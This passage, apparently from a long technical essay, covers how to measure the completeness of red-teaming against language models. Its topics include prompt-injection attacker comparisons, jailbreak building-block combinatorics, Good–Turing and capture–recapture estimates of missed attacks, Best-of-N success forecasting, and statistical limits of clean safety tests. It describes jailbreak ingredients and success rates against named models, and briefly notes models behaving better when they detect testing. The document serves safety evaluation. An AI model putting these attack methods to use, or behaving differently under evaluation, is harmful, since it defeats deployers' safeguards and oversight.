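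They also compared the attackers at the same number of successes, since more successes give more chances to hit a new technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. This shrinks AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to two or three. The lead is about five, 26.0 against 20.8, if the comparison leaves out the scenarios that the fixed template had already broken.

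Damianakis and Psounis also measured variety without the catalogue. They hid each attack's goal, turned the text into a vector, and measured how far apart the vectors were. With one text-encoding model, AutoPI's and PIMiner's attacks were about equally varied, and with another, PIMiner's were more varied. When they left out the scenarios that the template had broken, AutoPI scored higher with both models. So AutoPI's attacks are probably more varied than the others', but by less than the counts of 31 techniques against 22 suggest.

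The metric puts AutoPI at a disadvantage because it credits a text for every technique in it, even if only one made the attack succeed. On IPI Arena, where the comparison used eight successes from each system, PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8, largely because PIMiner uses about five in each text. An attacker could raise its coverage by adding phrases that have no effect on the target.

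These checks compare attackers with each other, so they don't show that the catalogue is complete. Any technique missing from PIAtlas is left out of every attacker's score.

Coverage also depends on how broad the categories are. Three of the attackers covered all six classes on Qwen3.6-35B, so their class coverage is identical, although the number of techniques they covered ranged from 21 to 31. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a similar formula with only six categories of threat, such as data theft and misuse of tools. Their attacker found 47 vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B and reached full coverage. An attacker needs only one success in each of these broad categories to reach 100%, much as a single match was enough to cover a tactic in the ThreatForest test.

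### Combinations

Attackers rarely use one technique at a time. In the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the median attack combines three. The number of possible combinations grows quickly:

| Sub-techniques per attack | Possible attacks |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 132 |
| 2 | 132 × 131 / 2 = 8,646 |
| 3 | 132 × 131 × 130 / 6 = 374,660 |

AutoPI needs about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt on Qwen3.6-35B. Trying every triple once would take about 62 hours for a single scenario, and AgentDojo has 949 scenarios. AutoPI therefore specifies one sub-technique per attack, though its successful catalogue attacks contain about two on average. Its 91% coverage doesn't measure most pairs and triples, and a model that resists two techniques separately may still fail when an attacker combines them.

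Testing whole techniques instead of sub-techniques would cut the triples to 5,984. A tester could also begin with common combinations. More than three-quarters of the benchmark templates draw on only one or two classes, and the most common pair, instruction manipulation with structural spoofing, appears in 1,633 of the 4,663. But these frequencies reflect what the benchmark makers chose to write, so a rare combination might be the most effective.

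Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, had the same problem with jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They assembled 67 building blocks, such as a persona, a text encoding or a follow-up message. Even with restrictions on which blocks can go together, these make over 100 million different jailbreaks. They tested 1,500, less than 0.0015% of the total. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

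A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert's were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the numbers were 18 and 231, and on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there were none. Choosing combinations well mattered far more than trying a lot of them. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively, though, since both sets of jailbreaks did best in the same areas.

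### Correcting for near-duplicates

Many of the expert's 385 successes share most of their building blocks, so they represent fewer than 385 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues correct for this when they estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. If ten working jailbreaks are variations on one idea, the attacker has only that idea to find, and the search will probably take longer than if the ten were unrelated.

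To measure the overlap between two jailbreaks, they first remove any building blocks common to every jailbreak in the test. They then divide the number of blocks the two jailbreaks share by the number that appear in either. Suppose one jailbreak uses a persona, an encoding and a claim of authority, and another uses the same persona and encoding with a follow-up message. The two share two of four blocks, so their overlap is 0.5.

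The full method gives more weight to jailbreaks that are more likely to pass the tests. If all n jailbreaks have equal weight and every pair has the same overlap ρ, the effective number of different jailbreaks is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten jailbreaks count as 10 if they don't overlap and as 1 if they are all identical in composition. With an overlap of 0.5, they count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, and the estimated cost of finding a distinct one is 5.5 times as high as with no overlap.

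The same idea helps in interpreting AutoPI's results. Damianakis and Psounis use the same measure of overlap to report how much the techniques in two successful attacks differ on average. The average overlap was 0.25 for AutoPI and 0.67 for Climbing the Hill. With hundreds of successes of equal weight, the formula gives roughly 1 / 0.25 = 4 effectively different attacks for AutoPI and 1 / 0.67 = 1.5 for Climbing the Hill. These figures are rough, and using fewer techniques per attack helps AutoPI's figure, but they are useful because a count of successes doesn't show how much the attacks repeat each other.

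The correction can overstate or understate how different two jailbreaks are, because it compares their building blocks and not what happens inside the model. Two jailbreaks with no blocks in common might exploit the same weakness, and another jailbreak might work only because one block was changed. For the email assistant, a practical test is to fix the weakness behind one successful attack and see which other attacks stop working.

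### Neuron coverage, an earlier attempt

Software engineers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. It is little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small unit in a network that outputs a number, and a test suite covers a neuron if at least one input pushes that number above a chosen threshold. In one network, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the neurons, and in another they covered 83.6%. The paper presented neuron coverage as a good measure of how thorough a test suite is.

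Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues point out in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that this assumes raising neuron coverage makes the tests better. Dong, Liu and colleagues had already tested a related assumption in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each one in three ways, and retrained it on the resulting adversarial examples, which gave them 100 models in all. Eight coverage measures had limited correlation with the models' robustness, and improving coverage didn't help make the models more robust.

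Neuron coverage seemed to work because tests designed to raise it found faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a better explanation for why they found them, which is that the tests also searched for adversarial examples. These are so widespread that the search would probably have found some regardless of coverage. A later replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found that coverage-guided tests were less effective than gradient-based attacks.

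Researchers have since tried neuron coverage on language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreaks and ordinary requests activate different neurons, and used the difference to tell them apart with 93.6% accuracy. That could make a good jailbreak detector, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly anyone has tested the model. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) still describes using neuron coverage to measure testing as largely unexplored.

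Technique coverage has an advantage over neuron coverage, because a technique counts only when an attack using it succeeds, so engineers get a real failure to study for each technique covered. But the assumption that training on more varied attacks makes a model more robust needs the same kind of test, and Damianakis and Psounis haven't trained a model on AutoPI's attacks. They cite a study of jailbreaks in which training on a wider range of skills, with the same number of examples, improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks. For prompt injection, the obvious experiment is to train one copy of a model on AutoPI's attacks and another on an equal number from Climbing the Hill, then test both against an attacker that had no part in the training.

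## Estimating the attacks that testing has not found

A catalogue can't show which techniques are missing from it, but a team can judge whether it has missed some by counting how often each technique appears among its successful attacks. Suppose a team has collected 200 successful attacks on the email assistant. If every technique appears dozens of times, another 200 successful attacks will probably reveal few new ones. If many techniques appear only once, the team has probably missed others by chance.

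Biologists ask the same question about species. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip, as Eriksson recounts in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026). According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War, found a way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

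### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a team has n successful attacks, and s techniques appear exactly once among them. The Good-Turing estimate is that s/n of future successful attacks will use a technique the team has not yet seen.

To see why, remove one of the n attacks at random and treat it as the next one to arrive. Its technique is absent from the remaining attacks only if that technique appeared exactly once among all n. This is true of s attacks, so the chance of removing such an attack is s/n.

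The algebra gives the same answer. Say that technique y accounts for a share p_y of the attacker's successes. The chance that n independent successes all miss it is (1 − p_y)^n, so the expected share belonging to unseen techniques is

M(n) = sum over all techniques of p_y × (1 − p_y)^n.

The chance that technique y appears exactly once in n successes is n × p_y × (1 − p_y)^(n−1), because any of the n could be the one that uses it. Adding this up over all techniques gives the expected value of s, and dividing by n gives

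(expected s) / n = sum over all techniques of p_y × (1 − p_y)^(n−1) = M(n − 1).

The estimate doesn't require knowing each technique's share or even how many techniques exist. It is slightly too high on average, because it describes the situation with one observation fewer. *Forking* (2026), which applies the same identity to the ways a text can continue, notes that the estimate always equals 100% after a single observation. The average excess soon becomes negligible, since it is at most 1/n, where n is the number of observations, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains.

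If 12 techniques appeared only once among the 200 successful attacks, about 12/200, or 6%, of further successes by the same attacker should use a technique that the team hasn't seen. This is a share of attacks, which can be very different from the share of techniques. A standard formula from ecology estimates the number of unseen techniques by squaring the number seen exactly once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. If six techniques appeared twice, the estimate is 144/12, or 12 unseen techniques, all of them rare.

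The 6% is also uncertain. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, so the 12 could easily have been 9 or 15, which would give 4.5% or 7.5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the techniques are. With at least 95% confidence, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n).

For 200 attacks, the guaranteed margin of error is 36 percentage points, so the range is 0% to 42%. The usual error is much smaller, but a team would need about 64,000 successful attacks to guarantee an error of at most two points.

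Like technique coverage, the estimate depends on how broad the categories are. With narrower categories, more of them will probably appear only once, which raises the estimate.

### How software testers use it

A fuzzer is a program that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each input as an animal that a biologist has caught, and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. In the main example, the fuzzer AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in many browsers:

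| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | About 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last two rows show why a tester shouldn't stop just because nothing new has turned up for a while. At 12 hours, more time had passed since the last discovery than later in the test, even though new paths were still arriving ten times as fast.

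AFL found no crashes all week, but the estimate is still useful because Böhme counts a crash as a new species even if it happens on a familiar path. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore can't be higher than the chance that it produces a new species. A red team could do the same by recording, for every attack it sends, the sequence of tool calls the email assistant makes and whether a file leaked. It could then count new sequences even before any attack had succeeded.

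Estimates of the total number of species are less reliable. After 12 hours, the ecological formula implied that libjpeg-turbo had about 6,370 paths that AFL could reach. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. Eriksson explains that predictions get harder the further ahead they go. Forecasting the discoveries in a second sample no larger than the first is manageable, but going much further requires an assumption about how quickly the species get rarer.

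Attacks that combine several techniques cause another problem. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes the equivalent in software with an imaginary program whose 100th run enters a long, rarely used section of code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so s/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's solution is to count the runs that contain at least one such element. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the original's.

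Two of AutoPI's six successful attacks on Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't use the fixed template. If each of those two contributed two techniques that appeared in no other attack, s/n is 4/6, or 67%, while Lee and Böhme's method gives 2/6, or 33%. Six attacks are far too few for either estimate to be reliable.

### An upper bound for users

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) takes the formula Böhme used for a machine's random inputs and applies it to bug reports from users. If n users of a test version each report the bug they ran into, and s bugs have exactly one report, then s/n estimates the chance that the next user runs into a bug that nobody has reported.

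They recommend treating s/n as an upper bound when deciding whether to release software. They argue that the estimate is too high on average, because the formula attributes every bug with one report to an endless supply of very rare bugs, and some bugs with one report are ordinary ones that happened to turn up once. They say it errs towards overstating the risk, "never understating it".

That is true of the average but not of each sample. They simulated a program with 20 bugs that users meet equally often, and drew many samples of each size:

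| Reports in the sample | Average estimate | Average true risk | Samples in which the estimate reached the true risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the supposed upper bound was too low in almost half of the samples. The 89% for 100 reports looks better than it is. In about 89% of those samples all 20 bugs had already turned up, so the true risk was zero and any estimate would have reached it. In nearly all the others, at least one bug was still hidden and the estimate was too low. (A hidden bug accounts for 5% of users, so the estimate would have needed five bugs with a single report, and the average was below one.)

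Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest adding a margin for sampling error. But with 25 reports, the guarantee quoted above allows an error of more than 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out.

Their method also needs a record of every encounter. Public bug archives mostly list each bug once, however many people encountered it, which would make nearly every bug look rare. Red teams can create the same problem by deleting duplicates. If the email assistant's team keeps only one example of each successful technique, every technique appears once, so s equals n and the estimate is 100%.

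### Why red teaming strains the method

The estimate describes the next success by the same attacker. Böhme similarly notes that statistics from the fuzzer AFL cover only inputs it could generate from its starting files and its rules for changing them. The successes of an attacker that can only write emails provide no information about other ways into the system.

A narrow attacker can even make the testing look more complete. Suppose the attacker with 200 successes settles on fake error messages and uses them for its next 800 successes. The estimate falls from 6% to 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The new estimate fairly describes what this attacker will do next, but the team has learned nothing about the assistant's other weaknesses. A trained attacker that has converged on one technique tends to produce this kind of record.

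The derivation also assumes independent draws, whereas an adaptive attacker builds each attempt on earlier ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied fuzzers that learn from which inputs reach new code. The paper found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially" underestimate the true risk, because they rely on past discoveries while the fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises over time. It also found that an engineer might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach an acceptable level of risk.

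Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to AFL's adaptive search.

Lee and Böhme found errors in the opposite direction, which occur because code elements that appear together inflate s. Attacks on language models have both problems, since they combine techniques and many attackers adapt. A red team therefore can't assume that its estimate is conservative.

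Even a perfect estimate would only measure frequency, which matters less to an attacker than to a user. A bug that affects one user in a million is a minor problem for users, but an attacker who learns of it can use it every time. If the company blocks every technique the team saw, an attacker who wants the budget has a strong reason to look for the techniques behind the other 6%.

### Different searchers find different bugs

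A company can learn how much its attacker misses by running a second one. The best recent evidence comes from AI systems that look for vulnerabilities in source code. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 publicly listed vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. They gave ten small or inexpensive models the vulnerable code and told them which files to examine, but not what was wrong. A judge model gave credit only if a report identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and harm as the listed vulnerability.

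Each model made four passes over the code with a short security briefing that a model had written beforehand, and four without:

| Search | Vulnerabilities found, out of 95 |
| --- | --- |
| Four passes by the best model, GPT-5.6 luna | 65 |
| One pass by each of the four leading models | 68 (expected) |
| Twelve passes split between three inexpensive models | 70 |
| All forty passes with the briefing | 84 |
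| All eighty passes | 85 |

Three more passes after the first added roughly 12 to 20 vulnerabilities to each model's total. But four passes by four different models found slightly more than four passes by the best model, even though the other three were weaker. The twelve cheap passes cost $66, compared with $128 for GPT-5.6 luna's four.

The increase to 84 comes from more passes as well as more models, so it doesn't measure the value of variety alone. But the other models found at least 19 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 luna missed in four passes with the briefing. An estimate based on GPT-5.6 luna's results would describe what it was likely to find on a fifth pass, and it might never have found many of those 19, however many passes it made.

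With the briefing, 11 vulnerabilities were missed by every model, nine of them in C code. The models all ran in the same scanning program with the same style of instructions, so a different design might have found some of them. The benchmark also includes only vulnerabilities that a system built by AISLE, the company behind the study, had already found, so any that system missed are not among the 95.

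Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searchers' findings to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one red team finds 20 weaknesses in the email assistant, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found half of all weaknesses, the total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain.

This estimate works only if the teams' chances of finding a weakness are independent. If both teams tend to find the easy ones, their lists overlap more and the estimated total is too low. HoF-Bench suggests that this is a serious problem for AI searchers, since every model found the same 21 vulnerabilities and missed the same 11.

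The company can also use a second attacker to test a Good–Turing estimate directly. If the estimate from the first attacker's record is 6%, but 30% of the second attacker's successes use techniques that the first never found, the company knows that the 6% applies mostly to the first attacker.

### Forecasting success over many tries

Other researchers forecast how often a known attack will succeed when someone tries it many more times. The opening calculations for the email assistant showed that the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K can be very inaccurate when some cases are much easier than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating how the chance of success varies between harmful requests.

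Their estimator, SABER, assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After n tries at each request, it fits the curve to the number of successes and predicts the attack success rate (ASR) for a larger number of tries, N:

ASR at N tries = 1 − (1 − ASR at n tries) × (n/N)^α.

α comes from the fitted curve, and a larger α means the share of requests that still fail shrinks faster with more tries. Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded within 50 tries and α is 0.3. The share still failing after 1,000 tries should be 0.4 × (50/1,000)^0.3, or about 0.16, so the predicted ASR is 84%.

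Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER with three jailbreak methods, two target models and two judges on 159 harmful requests. SABER used the results of 50 tries to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for the baseline. The baseline assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true one, so it predicts that a request that failed in all 50 tries will never succeed.

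Testing each attack only once can misidentify which would succeed more often over many tries, because their success rates grow at different speeds. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes letters and capitalization was less successful on the first try than a trained attacker called ADV-LLM. It had overtaken ADV-LLM by the 15th try, and at 1,000 tries its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

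Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the assumption that α stays fixed. In tests with up to 10,000 tries per request on two small Qwen models, the requests that had not yet succeeded began to succeed at an increasing rate. Biroli's alternative, fitted on at most 100 tries, predicted the share of requests that had still not succeeded to within a factor of about 1.2, while the beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. SABER's published predictions from 100 tries fit this criticism, since they were too low in nine of 12 cases and too high in two. A company should probably treat SABER's forecasts for very large numbers of tries as optimistic about its model's safety.

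The judge's mistakes also affect both methods' estimates. When people checked one Qwen model's answers that Biroli's main judge had counted as jailbreaks, they considered only 14% harmful. Biroli's method still forecast well with a stricter judge, but it predicted much lower success rates.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model in public use receives many different requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller test to forecast how likely the worst of these requests are to produce a harmful behaviour. They measure the probability that each test request produces the behaviour. This probability is often tiny but above zero, even for requests that appear to fail. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities.

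In their model, if the probability is written as 10^−k, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 test emails typically has a 0.1% chance of making the email assistant leak a file (k = 3), and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1% chance (k = 2). The factor is 2/3, so k should be about 1.33 for 10,000 emails, a chance of nearly 5%, and about 0.89 for 100,000 emails, a chance of 13%.

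Jones and colleagues used 900 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 such requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear after release, but too rough to certify that a risk is below a strict limit. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

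### More tries of a known method

These forecasts all extrapolate from a known source of attacks. Feng, Liu and colleagues warn that their fitted values are specific to one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of requests. Jones and colleagues assume that requests after release resemble those in the test, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Biroli's model excludes methods that improve an attack step by step, such as GCG and PAIR.

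For the email assistant, a team could send 50 variations of one template in each scenario and forecast the results of sending 1,000. That forecast would be a much better entry for the leaf "the model follows the instructions" than the single-try figure, but it wouldn't have predicted how much better adaptive attacks did than fixed ones against a defence like MetaSecAlign.

A team can also measure how quickly new ideas lead to a success. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write up to ten different plans for getting an agent to carry out each harmful task. Their "discovery curve" plots the chance that at least one of the first k plans has worked. Against Qwen3-Next, the average score for how much of the harmful task the agent carried out was 67.8 with five plans and 72.7 with ten, so the later plans added little. Gemini 3 Pro may have been running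 out of new plans that work, but another model or a person might still find some.

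## What a clean test result proves

A Good–Turing estimate is based on a count of successful attacks, and a team may not have any. Suppose the team sends 300 test emails to the assistant and it never leaks the confidential budget. This is good evidence against a high leak rate for emails of that kind, but it can't distinguish a very low rate from zero.

### The rule of three

If each email independently has a chance p of causing a leak, the chance that n emails all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

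p = 3/n.

After 300 clean emails, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 clean emails in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the company believed before the test. For a leaf marked "no success in 30 delivered attempts", the upper limit on the success rate is about 10%.

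The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in one test. By the rule of three, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. That is a very good result, but it doesn't prove that browser-based prompt injection is solved.

A 1% limit on the leak rate may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because at that rate an attacker who sends 100 independent emails has a 63% chance of getting the file.

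### How far clean trials shift the odds

The rule of three gives a limit, but a company may also want to know how much a clean result should change its mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing a failure rate p with half that rate, because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. After n clean trials,

new odds of the higher rate = old odds × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

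Suppose the company thinks a leak rate of 1% is as likely as one of 0.5%. Each clean email multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After 138 clean emails the odds have halved, so the probability of the higher rate has fallen from 50% to 33%. After 458 they have fallen tenfold, and the probability is 9%.

The number of clean trials needed grows as failures get rarer:

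| Higher rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the company should wait until the odds that the assistant is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. The last column shows how many trials that takes, starting from even odds.

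These numbers also depend on using half the rate as the alternative. If the company compared a 1% leak rate with no leaks, 69 clean emails would halve the odds of the 1% rate.

Kaur assumes that a test can feasibly include at most 100,000 prompts. Even if all of them came back clean, the result couldn't halve the odds of any rate of harm below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

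The ceiling of 100,000 attempts is an assumption, and automated attackers can already reach it. With a million prompts, the boundary would fall to 1.4 in a million. But the formula assumes independent trials, and writing a million meaningfully different prompts is much harder than sending a million.

A more sensitive check is another way to get more evidence from a test, because it counts more events. For the email assistant, the team could count every attempt the model makes to send the budget outside, even if the mail system blocks the message. These attempts should be more common than leaks, so the team would learn more about the model from a clean result.

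Kaur also finds, correctly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In a 520-prompt test comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much information as one failure. But both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five of the prompts and one with a 0.5% rate should fail two or three. When the lower rate is half the higher, a single failure counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. If the higher rate is 0.1%, for example, one failure raises its odds by a factor of 1.5, while a clean result lowers them by a factor of 1.3.

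If the company only wants to know whether the assistant can leak a file at all, one reproducible leak is enough to show that it can. Clean trials can't rule out a leak, however many the company runs.

### Eight test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites are at least that long. If the model fails 0.1% of the time, the same chance requires 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100. That model would get through all 520 AdvBench prompts without a failure 59% of the time, and all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time.

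Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. The eight suites would detect it between 15% and 59% of the time (23% for AdvBench), and all but the largest would usually miss it.

The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the failure rates. The smallest and largest suites don't test resistance to attacks. XSTest's 250 prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench's 2,100 are multiple-choice questions. The percentages therefore show what tests of these sizes could prove, regardless of prompt quality.

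A large test can still use the wrong prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 requests that people had sent to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to those requests. But most of the requests were ordinary, and attack prompts should look different from ordinary ones. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

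### When the attacker adapts

The same reasoning works for an adaptive attacker if each trial is a whole campaign, from the first draft of an attack to the last. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. (q₀ can be above zero because an acceptable system may still fail occasionally, and because the judge may raise false alarms.) After n failed campaigns,

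new odds that the system is unsafe = old odds × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

A failed campaign is informative only if the attacker would have been much more likely to succeed against an unsafe system. Kaur's illustrative figures give these results:

| Success against an unsafe system | Success against a safe system | Failed campaigns | Reduction in the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 times |
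| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 81 times |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 times |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | None |

A single failed attack campaign in the top row provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test for a failure rate of 0.1%. Improving the attacker can therefore take far fewer resources than adding prompts. But an attack success rate (ASR) measured on unsafe systems gives only q₁, which is 0.9 in every row, so it can't show which row applies.

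Testers seldom know either rate. Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, which is a system the tester already knows to be unsafe. The company could switch off the defences in a copy of the email assistant and run the attacker against it. If the attacker gets the budget in 18 of 20 campaigns, q₁ is about 0.9 for that copy. According to Kaur, AI laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against them.

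A defenceless copy may also be too easy a test of the attacker. The released assistant's real weakness could be so subtle that the attacker finds it in only 30% of campaigns. With q₀ at 0.1, one failed campaign would then reduce the odds by a factor of 1.3, not 9. The same problem arises if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use.

q₀ is even harder to measure, because the company would need a system it already knew to be acceptably safe. It can at least assume a high value, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is and so errs on the side of caution.

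### Counting independent trials

An expert who sends the assistant a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second independent trial has to start again without using anything learned in the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas by counting every message as a trial. For example, AutoPI's 44,500 runs against Claude Haiku 5.5 covered only 97 scenarios, and most were revisions of earlier attempts, so dividing three by 44,500 would give a meaninglessly low limit.

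Fixed prompts aren't independent either if many of them come from the same template. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how similar the results within a template are. (Timm and colleagues' correction for near-duplicate jailbreaks has the same form.) Suppose a test has 520 prompts, with 25 from each template and ρ = 0.1. The effective number is 520/3.4, or about 153, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.6% to about 2%. This is only an approximation, and Kaur recommends reporting the exact limit for the full count alongside one from a statistical model that allows for the clustering.

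A similar problem affects Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The card reports harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that the card omits the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested.

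### Comparing two success rates

A company choosing between two models for its assistant will want to compare their attack success rates (ASRs). Chouldechova and colleagues treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals, methods, access and number of attempts, and on what counts as success. Two ASRs are comparable only if these conditions match and both tests measure the result accurately. Otherwise, it is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The comparison of 89% with 31% for two jailbreak methods is invalid because the methods were allowed different numbers of attempts.

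Two tests can use the same label for different goals. One study used 160 supposedly harmful requests and reported ASRs above 80% in its political category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Another category counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful, so a model could get a high ASR on this test just by being helpful.

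The attackers also have to match, so it isn't fair to develop attacks against one model and only replay them on the other. An adaptive attacker should follow the same procedure from the same starting point against both models, although the attacks it writes will differ.

Even when the same judge scores every model, its errors can bias the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. They recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method.

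A larger sample doesn't correct these problems; it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The critique doesn't apply to red teaming meant to find examples of failure.

### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test of how much a long, expensive search can prove. These two filters check what a user writes to a language model and what the model answers. Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The attackers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all ten.

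The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task over two months. The paper's headline figure is "over 3,000" hours because the estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to an unrestricted model's, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even by combining several methods.

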